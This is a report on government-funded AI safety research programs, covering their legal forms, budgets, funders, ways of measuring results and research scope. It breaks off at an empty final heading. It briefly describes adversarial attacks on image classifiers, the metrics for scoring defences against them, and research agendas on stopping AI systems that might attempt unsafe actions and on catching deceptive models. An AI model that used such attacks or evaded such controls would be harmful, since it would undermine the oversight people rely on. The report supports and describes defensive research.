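# Government grant programs for AI safety research and their early record

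## What the programs are and how public research money works

Government grant programs for AI safety research pay people outside government, mostly in universities and non-profit institutes, to look for ways to make AI systems behave safely. The earliest of the main programs began in 2017, when DARPA, the US defense department's research agency, began to ask what evidence would justify trusting a driverless vehicle. Most of the others began in 2023 or later. The other American funder is the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research at universities. Britain has two funders: the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), which is a directorate of the science and technology department, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which resembles DARPA in design. Canada runs a program through the research organization CIFAR.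 Some of these bodies fund a researcher's own idea and ask for reports, while others specify the work themselves and can stop paying at set points.

The case for public funding is that AI companies, though rich, spend less on safety research than it is worth to everyone. Suppose a company finds a reliable test for whether a model is deceiving its operators. Once the company publishes the test, every competitor can use it, and the public is safer whoever built the model. The company has borne the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so it has less reason to fund such work. DARPA gives an official version of this argument in *AI Forge* (2026), the announcement of a joint program with NSF, stating that many AI problems that matter for national security remain underexplored because they "lack immediate commercial applications". DARPA was launching a program and so had an interest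 in making this claim. Companies do fund some safety research. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the backers of one of the British programs.

### Who sets the work, and who can stop it

A grant is public money for research that the recipient designs. The recipient must submit reports but doesn't deliver a product to the state. Under the terms in AISI's *Grants*, for example, researchers propose a project, sign a Grant Funding Agreement, attend progress meetings and are paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones. This gives AISI leverage, because it can withhold a payment.

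Under a research contract, by contrast, the agency specifies the work and pays for it. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for a program on predicting what AI models can do, requires a team's method to predict a model's test results to within 5% for the simplest class of problem. The work runs in two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation, and government staff visit the teams and hold monthly calls with them. In an earlier call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA reserved the right to pay in increments and to split an award into options at prices fixed in advance. Such options let DARPA buy the first phase and decide later about the second. If it declines the option, the work ends without a cancellation.

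A cooperative agreement falls between a grant and a contract. Like a grant, it supports research rather than buying a product, but the agency's staff are substantially involved in the work, so they can argue for a change of course long before the agency considers withholding money. US agencies also use "other transactions", which are negotiated agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. The GARD call recommended this form to applicants who wanted something closer to a commercial deal. A team that completes a prototype under such an agreement may receive a follow-on production contract if the agreement provides for one, which can help bring the research into service.

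According to DARPA, the government's contracting officer has sole discretion over which of these forms an award takes, whatever the applicant proposes. The choice depends on the nature of the work, the degree of interaction it requires and "other factors". The range of allowed forms has also narrowed in recent calls. The 2019 GARD call allowed all four, and the 2024 AIQ call left out the plain grant. DARPA's (2025) call for SABER, a program on the security of battlefield AI, allowed only contracts and other transactions. Three calls are weak evidence of a policy, and SABER had a special reason to restrict the forms, since it provided for classified proposals.

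Research done under a government contract can still be public. DARPA expected GARD teams to publish without restriction and strongly encouraged AIQ teams to release their software under open-source licenses.

### The British and Canadian programs

AISI's first scheme was the Systemic Safety Grants. The institute announced it at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and opened it that October with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The scheme funds work on systemic AI safety, which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI, such as hospitals or power grids, rather than changing the model. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argues that the danger lies partly in a model's surroundings. AISI planned around 20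 exploratory projects, with larger bids to follow, and chose 20.

The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. It offers grants to universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad to study unresolved questions in AI safety and security. It also aims to tie outside researchers more closely to AISI's priorities.

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which the UK government launched on 30 July 2025 with an international coalition of public, corporate and philanthropic backers. Alignment means making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Besides grants, the project can offer computing credits, advice from AISI's researchers and, for commercial ideas, investment from private funders. When AISI named the first recipients in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it promised a new round for summer 2026. It has since closed applications and says a similar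 program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants.

In ARIA's Safeguarded AI program, which began in 2024, researchers write a formal model of some part of the world and a precise statement of what "safe" means there. The software that acts in that world, called the controller, must then come with a proof certificate. This is an argument, which a computer can check quickly, that the controller meets the safety statement within the model. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the program aims to have fleets of AI agents do this modeling and checking for critical systems. ARIA has closed some of the projects while others continue, and in September 2026 it was still taking applications for work on cybersecurity.

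Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and placed the institute's research program at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to support academic work on safety. Both organizations also back the British-led Alignment Project, and Davidson (2025) advertised its call to CIFAR's readers in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*.

### The American programs

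NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023 in partnership with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is a machine or software with components trained from data. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* called for foundational research leading to such systems with safety "ensured with high levels of confidence". It required rigorous evidence for any claim to have built one, either from mathematical proof or from analysis supported by experiments. NSF has since archived the program.

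DARPA's longer line of work began with Assured Autonomy, announced in August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). Assurance is evidence that a system will behave safely under stated conditions. Existing methods of producing it relied on the assumption that a system stops learning once it enters service. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* proposed "continual assurance," in which engineers make a provisional case for safety at the design stage, then monitor and update it while the system operates.

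GARD followed in 2019 and dealt with deception attacks, in which someone alters a model's input to make it err. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats the standard example of a stop sign with small visual changes that a car's software reads as a 45 mph speed limit. Defenses at the time tended to stop one known attack but fail against the next. GARD was planned to last 48 months and sought defenses against whole classes of attack.

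Two further programs try to make AI dependable by changing how it is built. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which dates from 2022, combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning, an older technique that uses explicit rules and symbols. Its program manager, Alvaro Velasquez, told CSIAC, a defense department information center, that this combination was the key to trust in autonomous systems. The second program, CLARA, dates from February 2026. Daigle (2026) reported in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that DARPA officials think developers add reasoning tools to a language model after it is built and get weak assurance as a result. The officials want the two built together, to combine the language model's speed with the reasoning tools' checkable proofs.

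Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), from 2024, tests the hypothesis that mathematics and better measurement can guarantee what a model will and will not be able to do. SABER, from 2025, is meant to give the military a team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems to find their weaknesses. In SABER's case the government is close to an ordinary customer, so the argument that the benefits spill over to everyone is weaker.

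The newest program, AI Forge, stems from a recommendation in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, quoted by DARPA (2026), for a program on interpretability (making a model's workings understandable to people), control, and robustness against attack. DARPA and NSF developed it in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that shares the abbreviation CAISI with the Canadian institute. According to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, Riverside Research, rather than either agency, administers the awards and signs 12-month subcontracts with the universities that a governing council selects. The first round of applications has closed. In October 2026, the defense department named AI Forge among the joint interests in a new agreement with NSF, in a statement published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as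 *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*.

In the table, "usual contract" marks DARPA's general practice where the program's announcement did not specify a form.

| Program | Start | Body | Legal form | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | DARPA | Usual contract | Ended |
| GARD | 2019 | DARPA | Contract, grant, cooperative agreement or other transaction | Planned 48 months over |
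| ANSR | 2022 | DARPA | Usual contract | Teams selected |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | NSF, with private partners | Grant | Archived |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 2024 | AISI, with two public research funders | Grant | Closed to applicants; 20 projects chosen |
| AIQ | 2024 | DARPA | Contract, cooperative agreement or other transaction | Under way |
| Safeguarded AI | 2024 | ARIA | Agreement with each team | Under way; cybersecurity call open in September |
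| Canadian AI safety research program | 2024 | CIFAR, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Grant | Also a partner in the Alignment Project |
| Challenge Fund | 2025 | AISI | Grant | No closing date on AISI's website |
| Alignment Project | 2025 | AISI, with a coalition | Grant, plus computing credits | Closed to applicants; repeat in 2026 unlikely |
| SABER | 2025 | DARPA | Contract or other transaction | Proposals closed in May 2025 |
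| CLARA | 2026 | DARPA | Usual contract | Launched in February |
| AI Forge | 2026 | DARPA and NSF | Subcontract through Riverside Research | First round closed |

### What counts as a result

Research results can be judged at three levels. The first is output, meaning a paper, dataset or tool that anyone can inspect. A list of publications establishes only this level. The second is use, when people outside the funded team rely on the output. The third and highest is effect, when systems in service fail less often or do less harm when they fail.

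In December of GARD's third year, for example, DARPA (2021) opened the program's tools to outside researchers. DARPA's *GARD* lists a platform called Armory for running repeatable tests of defenses, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of images for studying physical attacks on object detectors, and some deliberately typical defenses for researchers to practice on. These are outputs, and showing that they are used would mean naming a laboratory or company that runs Armory on its own models. DARPA calls this step transition, the adoption of a result by an agency or company that will use and maintain it. Its AIQ call scores applicants on their ability to bring about transition, but a high score at that stage is only a prediction.

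Demonstrations are harder to classify. ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, reported that teams in Assured Autonomy tried their tools on a Boeing test aircraft, a military vehicle and a model for an undersea craft. These trials go further than a paper, but they took place inside the program, and Sandeep Neema, the program manager, said that important work remained before real-world deployment. Planned releases also shouldn't count until they happen. The program's own *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* describe a toolbox released through a research platform and list its release through a defense department platform as "planned", so only the first counts on this evidence.

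DARPA's *AI Forge* presents nearly 130 responses from universities as validation of an urgent national demand. In late August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. Universities respond to offers of money, so their interest is little evidence that the research will be good.

Effect is the most important measure of a program, but it may be nearly impossible to observe. Neema based the case for Assured Autonomy in 2017 on the difficulty of measuring safety. Showing from accident rates that a driverless vehicle is as safe as a human driver would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and simulation gives little confidence about rare disasters. If engineers cannot easily measure the vehicle's safety, an evaluator is unlikely to be able to measure how much one grant improved it. A program that is a few years old should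 therefore not be judged a failure for lacking evidence of effect, but its funder should not claim an effect without that evidence.

A last complication is additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the grant. For example, a charity might promise to pay for a university group's plan to build a tool for catching deceptive models. If the group takes a government grant instead and finishes an excellent tool a year later, the grant's additionality is close to zero, because the group would have built the same tool anyway. At most, the government can claim credit for whatever the charity did with the money it saved. If there had been no charity, and the group would have needed three years without the grant, the group would have finished the tool two years sooner because of the grant.

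AISI's Challenge Fund asks applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur", but applicants know which answer to give, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the money. The closest substitute is to compare funded projects with those that narrowly missed out. In its first round, AISI invited 101 teams to submit full proposals to the Alignment Project and funded 60. The other 41 were presumably somewhat weaker on average, so the comparison would slightly overstate the grants' effect. But if most of those teams did the work anyway with other funding, AISI should claim much less credit for the 60 it funded.

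## How much money there is and who puts it up

The 60 alignment projects that AISI chose in its first round share a £27 million fund. Officials have repeated that figure since February 2026, but it doesn't show how much cash the researchers received or how much of the money came from taxpayers.

Public money goes through four stages. A government announces a sum it intends to spend, commits it by setting it aside for a program, awards it by signing agreements with recipients, and pays it as they do the work. The sum can be smaller at each stage. In May 2024, for example, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, announced £8.5 million for the Systemic Safety Grants. When a new government opened the scheme that October, it offered £4 million for the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The other £4.5 million was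 to follow in later phases.

### From £15 million to £27 million

The Alignment Project launched in July 2025 with "over £15 million" in backing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, which the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described as "now available", a term that can include money not yet awarded. In March the AI minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that a consortium was "distributing up to £27m", which makes the figure a maximum. AISI has since stated on its website that the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects, which is the firmest of the official descriptions because an award has a named recipient.

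The amount paid will stay below the amount awarded for some time because AISI pays in arrears. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, recommends that the coalition's projects in general last 6 to 24 months. A two-year project that began in spring 2026 would receive its last payment in 2028. If some teams stop early, the coalition will pay less in total than it awarded.

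OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £12 million increase. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the pledge as $7.5 million, which implies a rate of $1.34 to the pound in February 2026. The rate was nearly the same in October, when Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At $1.34, the whole £27 million is about $36 million.

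That leaves £6.4 million of the increase without a named source. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and investment funds joined the coalition at the same time as OpenAI, but AISI gave no figure for any of them. Some of the money could also have come from existing backers who raised their contributions.

### What an average award would be

The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. This is within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million, but a typical project may have received much less than £450,000 in cash.

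One reason is that some of the support is in kind. AISI decides case by case how much of a team's package is cash and how much is computing credits or researchers' time. At the launch, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, promised up to £5 million in credits. AISI has not made clear whether the £27 million includes them. If it does, and AWS provided the full amount, the cash comes to £22 million and the average falls to about £367,000. The difference matters to a university, which can hire a researcher with cash but can use AWS credits only to run experiments on Amazon's machines. Credits are also hard to value, because a company presumably counts them at the price it charges customers, which may be well above its own cost of providing the computing.

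The British government has reported public and private contributions more clearly elsewhere. In October 2026 it promised £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists separately from the public money. The credits are nominally worth up to twice the public funding, which a single £300 million total would have hidden.

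Private investors receive a stake in the company in return for their money, so their funding isn't a grant. AISI told applicants that universities and non-profits would typically receive grants, while companies might receive this kind of investment. If the £27 million includes any private investment, the average grant is even smaller.

Even if the whole sum were cash, the average could mislead. Suppose 20 of the 60 projects received £1 million each. The other 40 would share £7 million, or £175,000 each, and the average across all 60 would still be £450,000. Project length also matters, since £450,000 spent over six months supports a team four times as large as the same sum spent over two years. And some of the cash goes towards the host's overheads, because the eligible costs, which AISI covers in full, include a share of the host's rent, utilities and administration.

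### The British state's share

Neither the government nor AISI disclosed the state's own cash contribution when they announced the fund. The coalition has 16 members, including AISI, and OpenAI is the only one whose cash contribution appears in the announcements. Subtracting its £5.6 million from the £27 million total leaves £21.4 million for the other 15. If the total also includes £5 million in AWS credits, £16.4 million remains. These are upper limits on the British state's contribution, which could be far lower because the 15 include Anthropic, Microsoft, the philanthropic foundation Schmidt Sciences and several other private funds.

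Three of the fund's members are British public bodies: AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. A full count of British public money in the fund would have to include all three contributions. Canadian and Australian public bodies are also members, so the total public share of the fund is probably larger than the British public share.

In its answers to applicants, AISI distinguishes projects "funded directly by AISI", for which it recommended four to six months, from the longer projects that the coalition funds in general. The partners' money therefore stays partly separate, and AISI must know which funder pays for which project. If AISI published each award's amount and funder, anyone could calculate the state's share and the average grant.

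The American program has a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the headline announcing its 11 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, NSF wrote that it "invests $10.9M". It named the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as a partner but did not give the partner's share. Open Philanthropy recorded a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to research projects in the program. Private money made up 46% of what NSF presented as its own investment if the whole grant went to these 11 awards, and less if NSF kept some for later ones.

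### Sums for the other programs

The table converts every sum at $1.34 to the pound, so conversions for sums from before 2025 are approximate. A dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

| Program | Total announced | Awards | Size of each award | Known private cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £15m ($20m) in 2025; over £27m ($36m) in 2026 | Over 60 projects | £50,000 to £1m ($67,000 to $1.3m) | £5.6m ($7.5m) from OpenAI |
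| Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m ($11.4m), of which £4m ($5.4m) in the first phase | 20 projects | Up to £200,000 ($268,000) | — |
| Challenge Fund | — | — | £50,000 to £200,000 ($67,000 to $268,000) | — |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9m (£8.1m) for the announced awards | 11 projects | $991,000 (£740,000) on average | $5m (£3.7m) from Open Philanthropy |
| AIQ | — | Several teams; one known contract | $3.7m (£2.8m) for that contract | — |

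The range of Challenge Fund grant sizes comes from the government's grant listing, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The largest grant, £200,000, is a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum, so the two schemes suit different work. It might pay for a small team for a year, but probably not for a new research group.

It is unclear whether AISI ever awarded the other £4.5 million for the Systemic Safety Grants. The 20 projects it chose match the plan for the first phase. With a maximum of £200,000 each, they received at most £4 million in total, the amount planned for that phase. By August 2025 AISI was encouraging teams that had failed in the first phase to apply to the Alignment Project. This may mean that a second phase never opened, but it is weak evidence, because applicants had asked AISI specifically about reusing their old proposals for the Alignment Project.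 For now, a total of British spending should include at most £4 million for this scheme and treat the rest as announced only.

NSF and the Alignment Project may have given a typical research group similar support, even though NSF's average award was just under $1 million and the Alignment Project's was £450,000, or about $600,000. Six of NSF's 11 projects involved more than one university or research institute, and one of those six involved three. Counting each institution once for every project it joined gives 18 shares averaging about $606,000, although NSF didn't necessarily divide the money equally among partners.

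The only confirmed DARPA sum is a contract under AIQ, its program on predicting what AI models can do. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a $3.7 million award to the software company to build the system that tests other teams' predictions. This contract is a poor basis for estimating the whole program's budget, because Kitware evaluates the work of the teams developing the mathematics, and its costs may be quite different from theirs.

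The better source for DARPA is the budget justification books that the defense department sends to Congress each year, which break down the agency's request. But DARPA can't spend the money it requests until Congress approves it, and a program's budget may cover government testing and support staff as well as research teams. The table lacks these budget figures and confirmed totals for ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the Canadian program, so its sums do not add up to what governments spend on AI safety research.

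### Philanthropy and AISI's own budget

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, approved $160 million (about £119 million) for Resolution, a new non-profit that does alignment research. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire £27 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far.

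The same questions about stages apply to Resolution's grant. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. The base alone, about £81 million, is three times the Alignment Project's total. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the grant on to outside researchers, so it will also be a minor funder in the same field.

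Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. In the launch announcement he called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". A year later he had more money for Resolution alone than AISI and its partners had gathered for 60 projects. Resolution says it pays well above academic and non-profit salaries and needs large amounts of computing, so each researcher there will probably cost more than one on a university grant. But it can keep a large team working together on connected problems, which is difficult to do with 60 separate grants. The Alignment Project spreads its money over many institutions and disciplines, so it depends less on any one group being right.

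Coefficient Giving's wider budget has grown just as quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone, nearly ten times the Alignment Project's total. Some of these commitments will fund several years of work. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, a forecasting and data group, is to receive $68 million over three.

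By comparison, government grants make up a small part of the money available to outside researchers. A public program can still matter if it pays for people and subjects that philanthropy neglects, but its size alone is no longer a good argument for it.

On 24 October 2026 the British Treasury set out an additional £120 million for AISI itself, and the Budget a few days later included it, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. At October's exchange rate, this is almost exactly the size of the Resolution grant. But the money is mainly for AISI's own work. The Treasury said it was for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards, and did not mention grants to outside researchers. AISI has said it expects to run more academic grants and may use some of this money for them. Until it does, the £120 million should not be added to the £27 million grant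 fund.

The Treasury also did not say how many years AISI's £120 million covers, though it said that the AI Economics Institute, another body in the same package, will receive £23 million over three years. AISI's money would come to £40 million a year if it also covers three years, or £120 million if it covers only one.

Money from two smaller items in the package could reach outside organizations. One is an additional £60 million for a scheme in which the state buys research and development, partly in AI security and assurance and partly in health and social care. The other is a £25 million challenge fund for companies working on AI and cybersecurity. Neither is a grant program for safety research like the Alignment Project, although some of the same researchers might apply.

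### Pooling public and company money

The simplest argument for pooling money is that it makes the fund larger. New contributions raised the Alignment Project's total by about 80% between July and February. At £450,000 a project, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI argues that joining an existing fund was also efficient, since AISI already had a selection process under way and many expert-reviewed proposals. The company's money could go to research within months, without a second call for proposals or a second group of reviewers. Pooling also lets researchers reach many funders with one application.

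Some safety experiments need more processing power than a university can usually afford, and others need access to the models that companies sell. AWS and Anthropic both offered computing resources at the project's launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. AISI also lets applicants request dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, provided the request is proportionate to the project. Cash grants of the same value might help less if each team had to negotiate its own access to machines and models.

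OpenAI's own staff concentrate on work that needs close contact with its most advanced models, and it also says that companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. Outside teams can study theories that would still be useful if today's methods of building AI stopped working. This is a good reason for a company to fund independent research, but it doesn't by itself justify sending the money through a government program. Sending it through AISI puts a public body between the researcher and OpenAI, which gives her less cause to please the company than if it had paid her directly.

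The objection to pooling is that AISI tests the products of companies that help fund its grants. OpenAI contributes about a fifth of the total. If it declined to contribute again, AISI would have to find another £5.6 million to run a later round of the same size, or fund about 12 fewer projects. This could influence people without any threat from OpenAI. Officials planning a critical publication would know about the gap in the budget, and so might researchers deciding whether to study a question that embarrasses a donor. OpenAI says its grant does not influence which projects are selected, but this doesn't address the pressure on what people propose or publish. There is no direct evidence that such pressure has changed any AISI project, but it would be hard to detect because there is no record of proposals that researchers decided not to write.

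Having several funders could restrict what grantees publish. Applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, given the number of funders. AISI answered that it would decide any restrictions case by case, depending on the source of the money and the type of project, and suggested that projects with venture capital might have to protect commercial information. A fund with only public money could set one publication rule for all applicants in advance.

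The objection applies more strongly to cash from companies than to computing and model access. The government could easily replace the cash, since OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 5% of the additional money that the Treasury found for AISI in October 2026. It could also buy ordinary cloud computing, but only the company that owns an unreleased model can provide special access to it. If the government wants to limit its dependence on companies, it could pay for the grants itself and accept companies' help mainly with what no one else can supply.

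Moving to philanthropic partners would only partly reduce the dependence. Resolution says that a large amount of new philanthropic money may soon arrive through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public. Donors whose wealth comes from these companies may be more independent than the companies are, but much of that wealth would still depend on the value of the firms whose models the researchers study.

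## What each call counts as safety research

Funders' calls for proposals differ on what counts as safety research. A proposal to defend driverless cars against altered road signs would have been what DARPA wanted for its GARD program. NSF would have rejected it because its call excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. AISI would also have rejected it for its systemic grants, because the work concerns the model rather than the roads, hospitals or markets around it.

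### NSF's demand for evidence

In its 2023 call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF asked for safety "ensured with high levels of confidence," meaning guarantees that hold across systematically generated data from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. It also asked for better ways to notice unexpected dangers after deployment. Developers usually score a machine-learning system on a fixed set of test cases, which NSF considered too weak for high-stakes uses because the system may later meet conditions that the test set lacks. But NSF did not ask for proof that a system is safe for every possible input, because it accepted that this may be impossible.

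Every applicant had to justify the learned components, state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, and explain why it mattered for that system. Applicants also had to list the conditions under which the safety guarantee would hold, provide a technique for determining how far the system met it, and rigorously validate that technique. A team with a delivery robot, for example, might promise that the robot will touch a pedestrian less than once in a million crossings if it travels in daylight and below walking speed. Anyone can check such a promise and see what it leaves out, such as crossings at night.

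NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of four labeled sections: Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. Teams asking for more than $800,000 also had to plan an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

NSF's call excluded four kinds of proposal: work on security against adversaries, work that applied existing machine-learning methods without attention to properties such as robustness, research on learning-enabled systems without attention to their safety, and work that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better standard performance, such as higher accuracy.

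### AISI's systemic grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was strict about where a project intervenes, whereas NSF was strict about evidence. On misinformation, AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* excluded training a model to make fewer false statements but included finding ways for people to trust legitimate digital content even while AI output stays unreliable.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) described the scope of its grants as "deliberately broad". According to its answers for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a project could study how a part of society is vulnerable to advanced AI over the next two to five years, gather data to understand the problem, or test a remedy. AISI gave examples from ten sectors. In finance, AI trading tools might unintentionally collude or trade on inside information, and researchers could simulate such failures or monitor markets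 in real time. In health, researchers could work out who is responsible for the risks when hospitals adopt AI, or build tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA. In energy, water and food supply, AISI was concerned that AI would encourage central control, so that a single failure or attack would do more damage.

The list also includes education and the labor market. A labor economist already studying AI and wages could have applied with few changes beyond a new introduction. AISI accepted the risk of attracting such applications because it wanted to crowdsource ideas and find research groups it knew little about or had underestimated.

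### The Alignment Project's two questions

The Alignment Project specifies the problem that research must address but leaves the method open. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires each project to address at least one of two questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they may attempt them. The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Safeguards around an uncooperative system could answer only the first question, because the second requires a change in how developers build or train the system.

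CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), the French version of the call, lists eleven fields that the research agenda uses to approach these questions. They include information theory, computational complexity theory, economics, learning theory, cognitive science, interpretability and empirical work on monitoring AI systems.

Some of these fields have a less obvious connection to AI safety. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, and many plans for training safe AI depend on a gap of this kind because they rely on people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for mathematical guarantees about such arrangements, and for proofs that some of them cannot work. Learning theory is relevant because a model can do well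 throughout training and still act unsafely in a new setting. The institute's *Learning Theory* calls for research to understand and control the factors that determine how a model applies what it learned to new settings.

Applicants did not have to choose a listed problem. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said some fields had more detailed entries mainly because it and its collaborators had worked on them, and that applicants shouldn't read this as a ranking. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told anyone unsure whether a proposal was in scope to apply and let AISI decide.

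### DARPA's numerical targets

DARPA defines a technical problem and sets how much of it a team must solve, and by when. In GARD the problem was deception attacks, which DARPA defined to include tampering with a system's training data as well as its inputs. It excluded data theft, robustness to ordinary noise, general cybersecurity and methods that only detect an attack. Teams building defenses had to protect systems that process still images, and also systems that process audio, video or both.

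DARPA scored a defense using four measurements of the system's accuracy:

- N is accuracy with no attack.
- P is accuracy under attack with no defense.
- B is accuracy under attack with an existing "baseline" defense.
- M is accuracy under attack with the new defense.

From these it calculated two ratios:

Defense Figure of Merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

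The figure of merit is the share of lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, so a perfect defense scores 1. The improvement ratio divides that recovery by the baseline defense's recovery. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of images correctly. An attack cuts this to 10%, the baseline defense restores it to 30%, and the new defense restores it to 50%. The new defense has recovered 40 of the 80 lost points, so its figure of merit is 0.5. The baseline recovered 20 points, so the improvement ratio is 2.

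DARPA raised both targets in each phase. In the table, the figure of merit comes first.

| Input | Phase 1 (12 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Above 0.3 and 1.3 | Above 0.7 and 2 | Above 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound | Above 0.3 and 1.3 | Above 0.7 and 10 | Above 0.95 and 100 |
| Video | Above 0.3 and 1.3 | Above 0.7 and 10 | Above 0.95 and 100 |

The defense in the example would pass Phase 1 and fail Phase 2. To pass Phase 3, it would have to raise accuracy under attack above 86%, almost as high as with no attack.

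In the example, even a perfect defense would score only 4 on the improvement ratio, because the baseline already recovers a quarter of the lost accuracy. The Phase 3 targets for sound and video required a score of more than 100, which even a perfect defense could reach only if the baseline recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy. Meeting the targets therefore depended heavily on how bad the existing defenses were. DARPA may have expected them to be very bad, since it noted that researchers had published no physical attacks or defenses for audio.

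DARPA warned against relying on the gap N − M, the accuracy still missing with the defense in place, because people can game it. A weak attack removes little accuracy, so the gap stays small even if the defense is useless. DARPA also planned to consider computing cost and energy use, because a defense might reach its target and still be too expensive to run.

DARPA required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of results across random samples of inputs. This could mean that nine in ten samples must reach the target, or only that the best tenth must. The first standard is much stricter, so a funder should specify which one applies before teams sign.

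### Who may apply

A funder can also exclude good work through its eligibility rules. NSF accepted proposals only from American colleges, universities and non-profit research organizations. Nobody could join more than one proposal per deadline or hold a leading role on more than two awards. NSF barred employees of its private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, from joining proposals, which kept the donors from funding their own staff.

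AISI's systemic grants required a project leader at an eligible organization in Britain, though up to 30% of the money could go to partners abroad. Unlike the Challenge Fund, the Alignment Project accepts companies as well as universities and non-profits. A start-up in Berlin could have applied to it but could not have led a bid to any of the other three programs. The Alignment Project's rules were less clear for people outside institutions. AISI invited independent teams on its website but asked for an organization's legal registration number on the application form.

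DARPA's CLARA program, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning, is open to universities. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) also allows a team to include an American working abroad if the team deals with any security risk. A researcher may join several CLARA teams but must explain how she will keep each team's work and confidential information separate.

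The table sets out the main rules. The Challenge Fund's topics come from UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches challenge fund*.

| Call | In scope | Out of scope | Main eligibility rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Systems with a stated and tested safety guarantee | Security against adversaries; safety as a by-product of accuracy | US colleges, universities and non-profits |
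| Systemic Safety Grants | Protecting sectors and infrastructure | Changes to the model itself | Leader based in Britain |
| Challenge Fund | Misuse, control, alignment and resilience; other topics welcome | Work outside AISI's remit | Universities and non-profits, British or foreign |
| Alignment Project | Reducing risks from misaligned AI | Work that addresses neither research question | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide |
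| GARD | Defenses against manipulated inputs | Data theft, ordinary noise, detection alone | No organization may both build defenses and run the tests |
| CLARA | Machine learning built around automated reasoning | Work mainly on hardware | Researchers may join several teams if they manage conflicts |

### Relabeling

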